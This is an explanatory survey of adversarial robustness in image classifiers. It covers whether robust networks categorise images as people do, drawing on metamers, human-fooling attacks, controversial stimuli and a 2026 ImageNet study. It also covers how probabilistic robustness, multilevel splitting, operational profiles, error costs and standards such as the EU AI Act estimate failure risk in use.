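Adversarial training makes a network ignore small changes that people also ignore. It might also lead the network to rely on the same features as people and to place its decision boundaries where people would. If so, robust accuracy would also measure agreement with people, and developers could run fewer experiments with human viewers. Several experiments support this idea, but a study from November 2026 found large disagreements between people and some of the most robust ImageNet classifiers.

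### Readable gradients

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, use a small model to explain why robust training might have this effect. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and one feature equals the label 95 percent of the time. Another 10,000 features are almost pure noise. Each has a standard deviation of 1 and an average only 0.03 away from zero, in the direction of the label. The mean of these 10,000 features predicts the label more than 99 percent of the time, so ordinary training relies on them. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can reverse the shift, which makes the mean wrong more than 99 percent of the time. No change smaller than 1 can flip the sign of the single strong feature. Adversarial training therefore favours strong features, which are presumably closer to the ones people use.

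Tsipras and colleagues looked for this effect in real networks by plotting the gradient of the loss at each pixel. The gradients looked like noise in ordinary networks, but followed edges and other visible features in robust ones. They also changed ImageNet pictures by an L2 distance of 40, far beyond the training radius of 1. Attacks on an ordinary network still looked like noise, while attacks on a robust one made the pictures resemble another class.

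This evidence came from the researchers' own inspection of the pictures, and they call it exploratory. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) went further and described robust training as giving a network a "human prior" over features. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out that such claims still rested mostly on visualisations. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that the perceptual alignment of gradients peaks at an intermediate level of robustness and then declines, though that result relies on the LPIPS similarity metric rather than human viewers.

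### Images that produce the same activations

Vision scientists call two stimuli metamers if they differ physically but look identical to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created the equivalent for neural networks. Their program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the activations at a chosen layer nearly match those for a photograph. The later layers then match too, so the network gives both images the same label. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise the object in the metamer.

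About 20 people in each experiment sorted the images into 16 categories. For ten ordinary networks, metamers from the last layers looked mostly like noise, and people did little better than guessing. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognise, but still harder than the original photographs. Training on random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not have this benefit.

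A network's robustness mattered surprisingly little to how well people recognised its metamers. Across 26 visual networks, the two had a correlation of 0.73, but mostly because adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Accuracy on ImageNet-C did not predict recognition either.

Feather and colleagues explain this by separating two requirements. A robust network must give the original label to every picture that people cannot distinguish from the original. For the network's metamers to be recognisable, people must recognise the original object in every picture that the network treats as equivalent to the original. A network that labels every digit "3" meets the first requirement for a picture of a 3 but fails the second.

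*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) tested images much further from the original. Its program alters an image to make the activations at a chosen layer as different as possible while roughly preserving the network's output for the object's class. Twenty-five people saw each image for 50 milliseconds and chose among 12 categories. They recognised images made using a network trained against L2 attacks more often than images made using an ordinary one. This advantage was largest when the program changed pixel values directly and shrank when it targeted deeper layers, where the changes affected things like pose. Networks trained against L-infinity attacks did not show this decline, but their images were tested only on other networks, not on people.

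### Attacks that also change people's answers

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) provides stronger evidence for a similarity. The researchers changed photographs of 224 by 224 pixels by an L2 distance of up to 30. A change of 30 spread evenly over the image moves each colour value by about 20 steps of 1/255. This is modest compared with the distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is typically about 130. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal.

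Attacks on an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Attacks on a network trained at an L2 radius of 3 led people to give answers that didn't match the original class about 90 percent of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

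People and the network still agreed when both switched to the same new label, so these results show that robust networks and people share some of the features that separate one class from another. The match is incomplete, because the change to a picture typically had to be about twice as large for people as for the network to switch the same share of answers. Many of the pictures with changes between these two sizes are ordinary adversarial examples, which switch the network's answer but not people's.

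Even attacks on ordinary networks can influence people if the experiment is sensitive enough. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing noise patterns. People had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The attacks changed each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. They targeted ten networks at once, some of which had a first layer that imitates the blur at the edge of human vision.

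As a control, the team flipped the same perturbations upside down before adding them to the pictures, which removed nearly all of their effect on networks. People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on the controls. To check that the attack did more than degrade the picture, the team also asked people to choose between "cat" and "dog" for pictures that showed neither, such as an airplane altered so that networks would classify it as a dog. People chose the class the attack targeted more often than expected by chance.

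Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph, for example one pushed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of only 2 steps of 1/255, people chose the copy that the attack intended on 52 percent of trials. A network that was not used to make the attack chose it on 85.3 percent. The effect on people is reliable, with 389 participants, but tiny. When people labelled a single attacked picture, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps.

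The answer options also affect the results of such experiments. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, argued that people can anticipate how a machine will label an adversarial image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people's choices and the machine's labels was weak and varied greatly from person to person and from image to image. It fell to near chance when they controlled for factors such as the choice of images and the available answers.

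People's answers depend on how long they look at a picture and what they can choose from, which complicates the idea of a human oracle with one fixed answer per picture. When Elsayed and colleagues write that their attack fooled people, they mean that people in a hurry disagreed with people who had time. Answers given without time pressure are a sensible standard for most purposes, but a safety test should state the viewing conditions it assumes. Extra time does not always remove the effect. In a cat-or-dog test without a time limit, Veerabadran and colleagues still found an error rate of 13.5 percent on attacked pictures, compared with 8.9 percent on controls. They suggest that such large changes to the pictures may hide useful details.

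### Images on which two classifiers disagree

The experiments with metamers and attacks each start from one network's responses and test whether people respond the same way. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, search for images on which two networks confidently disagree. People cannot agree with both, so every such image is evidence against at least one of the networks. The method needs no norm ball because it does not assume that the true label stays the same.

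For networks A and B and classes *a* and *b*, they score an image *x* as follows:

controversiality = the smallest of *p*_A(*a*), 1 − *p*_A(*b*), *p*_B(*b*) and 1 − *p*_B(*a*)

Here *p*_A(*a*) is the probability that network A gives to class *a* being present. Suppose A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B gives 0.1 to a 7 and 0.8 to a 3. The four numbers are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, so the score is the smallest, 0.8. The search starts from noise and follows the gradient of a smoothed version of this score. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75.

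On MNIST, 30 people rated how likely each of 820 images was to contain each digit. ABS, the classifier based on generative models that Tramèr and colleagues had also tested, matched the ratings best. On CIFAR-10, where 60 people rated images, the best match was a hybrid network that learns both to label images and to model which images are likely. Two adversarially trained networks came next, ahead of the ordinary networks, so robust training seemed to improve the match with people's ratings.

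None of the networks reached the noise ceiling, the limit set by differences between people and careless answers. Golan and colleagues calculate a lower estimate of the ceiling by comparing each person with the average of everyone else, and an upper estimate from the single set of predictions that would best fit all the participants. A network below the lower estimate is missing something that people have in common.

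The images on which two robust networks disagreed in these experiments often showed nothing that people could recognise. Such images prove that a network can be confident about nonsense, but they are weak evidence of where it divides one real class from another.

### The 2026 test of robust ImageNet classifiers

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, by Itay Reznik and colleagues, addresses this problem by searching only among images that the generative network BigGAN can produce. These images don't always look natural, but they contain object-like forms, and people mostly agree on how to classify them.

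The team chose two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). All four had undergone adversarial training at an L-infinity radius of 4/255, and they kept 42 to 62 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at that radius. For each pair of networks, the program assigned a different target class to each one, such as "lion" and "race car", and searched in four steps:

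1. Draw 22 sets of inputs for BigGAN. Each set has 128 numbers that vary the picture and two that control the mix of the target classes.
2. Generate a picture from each set and run it through both classifiers.
3. Multiply the probability that the first classifier gives its target by the probability that the second gives its own. A high product means a confident disagreement.
4. Shift the next draw towards the inputs with the highest products, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

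The search uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot affect it. The team collected 1,008 images, three for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs. Sixty people judged 168 images each, so every image had ten judgements. They had no time limit. For each image, they chose between the two target classes and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

| What predicts a person's choice | Agreement |
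|---|---|
| One of the four classifiers, on images that target it | 48.6–51.3% |
| One of the four classifiers, on images that target two others | 64.6–72.0% |
| One of 17 other robust classifiers, on all images | 60.7–73.2% (mean 67.3%) |
| Another person, on all images | 81.3% |
| The majority of the nine other people, on images that target one of the four classifiers | 85.0–86.8% |

Ambiguous images do not explain the disagreement in the first row. On images where all ten people agreed, the targeted classifiers matched them only 45.3 to 54.5 percent of the time. When a person was certain of their answer, the classifiers matched it 48.0 to 52.6 percent of the time, while the other people's majority answer matched it at least 92.6 percent of the time. A second analysis, which also accounted for the confidence of people and classifiers, found a weak correspondence between the two for the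 convolutional networks, of which there were two, and no statistically significant one for the transformers.

### How much the selection of images explains

The first row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search deliberately picked images on which the two targeted classifiers favour different classes. Each person has to choose one of those two classes, so every answer agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers. The average agreement across all four classifiers therefore has to be about 50 percent, whatever people answer, and the four reported results do average 50.0 percent. The experiment could only show how the agreement was divided among the classifiers.

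Reznik and colleagues tested whether a classifier that categorises images as people do could have stood out in their experiment. They replaced people's answers with simulated ones that followed a single classifier's preferences and varied about as much as real people's do. That classifier then agreed with the simulated people on 85.5 to 87.9 percent of the images that targeted it, and the other three would have to average about 38 percent. No classifier stood out in the real experiment, so none of the four has boundaries close to people's, though the 50 percent figure does not measure how far the classifiers' boundaries are from people's.

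The results for images that target other networks are more informative, because nothing in the design forces them towards 50 percent. Across the 17 additional classifiers, agreement with individual people was 14.0 percentage points lower than agreement between people (95 percent confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). These are still images that robust classifiers dispute, so the gap is probably much smaller on ordinary photographs. Pairs of these classifiers agreed on only 67.2 percent of images on average, so they do not share one alternative way of dividing up the classes.

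People might have weaknesses of their own that an attack on a single person's brain would reveal. Nobody can run such an attack, because it would require access to the brain's internal responses. Feather and colleagues doubt that such weaknesses are unavoidable, because several changes to a network's training or design reduced the network's weaknesses. The comparison with the 17 other classifiers in Reznik and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem, because the images target neither those classifiers nor any individual person.

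The study was also limited to classifiers from work on one kind of attack, L-infinity changes of 4/255, and to images from eight classes, many of them as different as a lion and a container ship. People who saw neither of the two target classes still had to pick one, and Dujmović and colleagues' results show that the available answers can affect agreement. A wider choice of answers might therefore change the percentages, but it seems unlikely to close a gap that persists when people are certain.

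### Why both sets of results can be true

Adversarial training controls a network's labels only near its training pictures. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an L-infinity radius of 4/255 allows an L2 change of at most about 6, while two ImageNet photographs are typically 130 apart. Training on these small regions provides almost no direct information about where the boundaries should lie in the large space between them.

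A made-up example with two features shows how a network can be robust, share a feature with people and still disagree with them. Suppose people label a picture "dog" when its shape feature *s* is positive and "cat" when it is negative. The network uses *s* + *t* instead, where *t* is a background feature that is always 0 in the training photographs. For a dog photograph with *s* = 3:

- The network's boundary is at an L2 distance of 3/√2, or about 2.1, so the network is robust to all smaller changes.
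- The most efficient attack lowers *s* and *t* equally. If it continues in the same direction, people also switch to "cat", at a distance of 3√2, or about 4.2.
- A picture with *s* = 3 and *t* = −4 is clearly a dog to people, but the network labels it "cat".

The second point resembles Gaziv and colleagues' finding that a robust network's attacks also change how people categorise an image, but that people need about twice as large a change as the network does. The factor of two here comes from giving both features equal weight. The third point resembles the 2026 images. A second network with a different irrelevant feature could label the same picture "dog", so a search for disagreements would find that picture quickly. An attack that starts from a photograph changes the shared feature along with the irrelevant one, so it can make the network and people seem more alike than they are.

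This also suggests that raising robust accuracy further will not necessarily make a classifier agree more with people. Among the 17 additional classifiers, Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy under attack and agreement with people, much as Feather and colleagues had found with metamers. Developers therefore need to measure agreement with people separately. They could try to improve it by training on human similarity judgements or, as Reznik and colleagues suggest, by training classifiers to model what the images in each class look like. The best networks in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments did the latter, but Reznik and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether it brings category boundaries closer to people's on ImageNet.

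## From measured robustness to the probability of failure in use

If a picture of a stop sign has a certified radius of 0.05, no smaller change to the picture can alter the network's label. But the radius doesn't measure how often a car's camera takes pictures outside that radius, how many of them the network misreads, or what the car does next. Risk depends on the probability of each mistake and the damage it causes. Two cars with the same classifier have the same certified radii, but the one that drives through snow every winter may be far more dangerous.

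### Whether attackers need small changes

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that most research on small changes has little to do with real security. Researchers usually assume that an attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may alter it only within a small norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches do try to evade automated detection, but they crop the video or film a television screen, because their viewers will tolerate visible changes.

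Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also blows signs over, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

An attacker can even submit unaltered pictures until the network gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this easier. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel compared, the best ordinary one mislabels 0.5 percent of unaltered pictures and the most robust one 6.4 percent.

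Resistance to small changes also did not protect against large, obvious ones. Gilmer and colleagues took Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network and changed only the background of each digit, with no limit on the size of the change. The digits stayed readable, but the network got all of them wrong. Drawing randomly placed lines across a digit also caused errors, typically within six attempts.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with part of it. He argues that an attacker can exploit an error that is easy to find and repeat, even if it affects only a small share of possible pictures. Developers should therefore estimate how often attackers will be present. Suppose every attack on the best ordinary CIFAR-10 network succeeds, while the robust one keeps 73.1 percent accuracy under attack. The robust network then makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 7.5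 percent of the pictures. The paper gives a similar break-even point, 7.1 percent, for another pair of networks.

Worst-case tests can be useful even when there is no attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion times from one that never fails. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing a one-in-a-billion failure, but the cameras on a thousand cars can take a billion pictures in less than a day. A worst-case search may find such a fault, but it cannot show whether the fault will occur once in a billion pictures or never.

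### The unsafe fraction of a region

The *unsafe fraction* is the probability that the network errs on a picture drawn at random from a region. Calculating it requires a rule for what counts as an error and a probability distribution over the region's pictures. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, write it as:

unsafe fraction = the integral over the region of *I*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)

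Here *I*(*x*) is 1 if the network errs on *x* and 0 otherwise, and *p*(*x*) is the probability density of *x*. For a norm ball, the simplest choice of *p*(*x*) makes every picture in the ball equally likely. Researchers call the probability of no error *probabilistic robustness*, so an unsafe fraction of 0.001 is a probabilistic robustness of 0.999.

A ball can contain an adversarial example and still have a tiny unsafe fraction. For example, the worst change within an L-infinity radius of 8/255 can fool the earlier linear classifier, which has 3,072 weights and a margin of 1.5. If all its weights are 0.02 in size and each input value instead changes independently by a random amount within the same limits, the chance of an error is below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of random numbers.

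No camera would ever produce that failure by chance, although an attacker could produce it immediately. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more against an effective attacker. For accidental failures, the fraction is more useful, provided the assumed distribution resembles the image changes that occur in use. Independent noise on every pixel, for example, is a poor model of fog or a dirty lens.

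### Estimating the fraction when failures are rare

The obvious method is to test random pictures and count the errors. If one picture in a billion fails, finding about ten failures takes ten billion tests. *Multilevel splitting*, a technique from the 1950s that Webb and colleagues adapted to neural networks, breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Draw 10,000 random pictures from the region and calculate the correct class's lead over its strongest rival in each.
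2. Find the level that separates the tenth of the pictures with the smallest leads from the rest, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the remaining 1,000 pictures at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the region or raises the lead above the level. The copies spread out over the part of the region where the lead is small.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new pictures. When at least a tenth of them have a lead of zero or less, record that share and stop.

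The unsafe fraction is the product of the shares from all rounds. Suppose five rounds each keep a tenth of the pictures, and in the sixth round the network errs on 30 percent. The estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million.

Each tenfold fall in the unsafe fraction adds one round, whereas plain sampling needs ten times as many passes through the network. A round moves each of the 10,000 pictures 1,000 times, which takes ten million passes. Estimating a one-in-a-billion failure therefore takes under 100 million passes, compared with the ten billion above. For common failures, plain sampling may need fewer passes.

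Without a cutoff, the procedure would never end if the region contained no failures, so the user sets a minimum probability, and the program reports zero once its estimate falls below that. A positive estimate comes with actual misclassified pictures, but a reported zero does not prove that the region has no failures, because the random steps may have missed a small, isolated group of them.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had shown that 172 of the properties could fail. Splitting found failures for all 172 and estimated a failure probability of zero for the other 328, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling took about three minutes and missed eight of the 172, even with ten billion samples. On a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, the two methods agreed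 wherever plain sampling was practical.

Another test tracked an MNIST network as it was trained to be provably robust at a radius of 0.1. Its unsafe fraction also fell at a radius of 0.2, but at 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 passes through the training data. The unsafe fraction at one radius is therefore an unreliable guide to the fraction at larger radii.

### Random changes and worst-case changes on the same networks

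*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists 15 papers on estimating such probabilities, some of which cover changes other than pixel noise, such as rotations. Far fewer papers try to improve the probabilities through training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes such training as a compromise between average and worst-case performance, because the network must withstand most changes but not all of them.

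*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 networks. It measured each network's resistance to noise only on pictures that the network labelled correctly without noise. The table gives four of its CIFAR-10 results, with noise that changes each pixel value by a random amount up to the limit shown. The "all pictures" columns show the published percentages multiplied by accuracy on unaltered pictures, which ignores the few errors that noise might correct.

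| Training | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Noise 0.03, initially correct pictures | Noise 0.03, all pictures | Noise 0.12, initially correct pictures | Noise 0.12, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 47.1% | 44.6% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 70.5% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 94.9% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial, aimed at large groups of failures | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 86.1% | 95.5% | 82.4% |

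The ordinary network mislabels every picture under attack, yet light noise rarely changes its correct labels. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training improves resistance to random noise "for free" holds only for pictures the network labels correctly without noise. Over all pictures, the adversarially trained network makes more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one under light noise, because it makes so many even without noise. Under heavy noise, the adversarially trained network does far better than the ordinary one. A developer therefore needs to know how much noise the camera will produce before choosing between them.

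In September 2026, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, proved a limit on the unsafe fraction that a network can be trained to lower. They express it as a divergence between two distributions, but the terms combine into a simpler form:

unsafe fraction ≤ average loss on randomly changed pictures / smallest loss at which the network can err

The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. A network that errs gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least 0.69. The unsafe fraction is at most the average loss divided by this minimum, so an average loss of 0.035 guarantees an unsafe fraction of at most about 5 percent. Guaranteeing a fraction of at most one in a million would require an average loss below 0.0000007, so the limit is more useful for guiding training than for certifying a very safe system.

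Their method trains on adversarial examples but gives less weight to those with the highest losses. For instance, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 might receive weights of 0.88 and 0.12. This consistently improved probabilistic robustness in their experiments.

All these results depend on the assumed distribution of changes. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimator for cases where that distribution is unknown.

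### Weighting each region by how often it occurs

An unsafe fraction describes the surroundings of one picture. To get a figure for a whole system, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, combine many such fractions. They use the *operational profile*, a term from software engineering for the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use. Their model has four steps:

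1. Divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, each small enough that all its inputs should have the same true label.
2. Estimate from operational data how likely the next input is to fall in each cell.
3. Estimate the unsafe fraction of each cell, judged against the true label.
4. Multiply each cell's probability by its unsafe fraction and add up the results.

The total is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input. As an example, suppose a car's camera meets only three kinds of scene. (Real cells would be far smaller, but the arithmetic is the same.)

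| Scene | Probability | Unsafe fraction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| Rain | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.00050 |
| Snow | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.00500 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00557 |

The network misclassifies an input with a probability of about 0.0056, or one in 180, and about 90 percent of these failures happen in snow, the rarest scene. Making the network perfect on clear days would hardly change this probability. If snow became twice as common and clear days correspondingly rarer, it would rise to about 0.0106 without any change to the network.

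### Results of the reliability model

Zhao and colleagues applied the model to three artificial datasets of points on a square and to two image collections:

| Data | Test error | Average unsafe fraction, all cells equal | Weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
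| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the main example, weighting raises the estimate because inputs are most common near the decision boundary, where the network makes most of its mistakes. On MNIST, weighting lowers the estimate by about two-thirds.

The estimates for the artificial data look too low. If the data follow the operational profile, as the model assumes, the ordinary test error estimates the same probability. For the sparse data, the test error is almost ten times the model's figure. A likely reason is that most cells contain no labelled point. In such a cell, the model uses the network's most common prediction as the true label, so a cell where the network is consistently wrong counts as safe. The gap is smallest for the dense data, which fits this explanation.

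The published confidence limits also need checking. For the main example, the paper lists an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.004899. With that variance, the paper's formula would give an upper limit of about 0.0088. The published limit is right only if the listed variance is actually a standard deviation.

The pixel space of pictures has far too many cells to test. For CIFAR-10, dividing it into cells 0.2 wide would give 5 to the power 3,072 of them. Zhao and colleagues therefore used another network to compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the profile in that smaller space and tested only the most probable cells. At the reported speeds, testing the 23,000 CIFAR-10 cells would take about 43 hours.

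Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the work to robots. Adversarial training lowered the estimated probability of misclassification for a simulated underwater vehicle recognising objects such as pipes and gas tanks. For a real ground vehicle reading traffic signs, however, it reduced average precision on unaltered pictures from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss may make the system less reliable overall.

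### What the model has to assume

The first assumption is that every cell has a single true label. Zhao and colleagues base it on the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between pictures of different classes. For MNIST, Dong and colleagues used balls of radius 0.3, but Tramèr and colleagues had redrawn digits within that radius so that people read them differently. Such digits invalidate a worst-case guarantee, but they probably matter much less for an unsafe fraction, because random noise would almost never produce one.

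The second assumption is that the operational profile is known. Developers often collect equal numbers of pictures from each class so that the network learns every class, even if some are rare in use. The profile may also change after the system goes into service. Zhao and colleagues suggest updating it from unlabelled operational data, which takes much less work than labelling new pictures.

The model also assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, which is doubtful for photographs because light and weather change many pixels together. It treats the errors in the different estimates as independent too. This affects the confidence limit, since a mistake in the assumed true labels could distort the estimates for thousands of cells in the same direction.

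### Mistakes with different costs

The probability of misclassification counts every error equally. Zhao and colleagues point out that a traffic light classifier makes a safety-critical mistake when it reads red as green, while the opposite mistake mainly affects performance. Their model can estimate each kind separately. A developer can then give each kind a cost:

expected harm = the sum over cells and wrong answers of (probability of the cell × probability of that wrong answer × its cost)

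Suppose reading red as green costs 100 units and reading green as red costs 1. Over the same 10,000 traffic lights, two networks make these mistakes:

| Network | Red read as green | Green read as red | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 | 42 | 240 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1,010 |

Network B makes fewer than half as many errors, but its expected harm is more than four times as high. People have to judge how harmful each error is, and that depends on the rest of the system. For example, stopping at a green light is more dangerous if another car is close behind.

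Zhao treats safety as a property of the whole system, not of the classifier. Dong and colleagues trace how a misclassified object could make their underwater vehicle navigate erratically and come too close to equipment. Their safeguards include acoustic guidance and a rule that the vehicle keeps the greatest safe distance when the classifier is uncertain. Under that rule, an uncertainty example might only delay an inspection.

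Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Dong and colleagues suggest using average human performance as the target, as studies of self-driving cars and medical diagnosis have done. This human benchmark differs from the human-tolerated range, which sets how much visual change a classifier should withstand. They note that underwater inspection may not have enough records of how often divers and remote operators fail.

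### What standards and law require

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, such as the verifiers described earlier, to assess the robustness of neural networks. The user still has to decide which region of pictures a proof should cover.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults, so its approach is closer to the system-level analysis of Dong and colleagues than to a test at one radius. Neither document's published scope mentions human perception.

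Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it, and where appropriate take measures against adversarial examples. The article sets no perturbation radius, maximum failure probability or list of approved tests, and does not make human perception the standard. A provider could therefore report a high robust accuracy without asking people what the altered pictures show.

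These duties do not yet apply. The law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 15 among the requirements that the European Commission proposed to postpone. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the final text in June 2026, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as biometrics, education and border control, now have until 2 December 2027. Those built into products such as lifts and toys have until 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. Cars are mostly outside Article 15 because the Act leaves them to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules.
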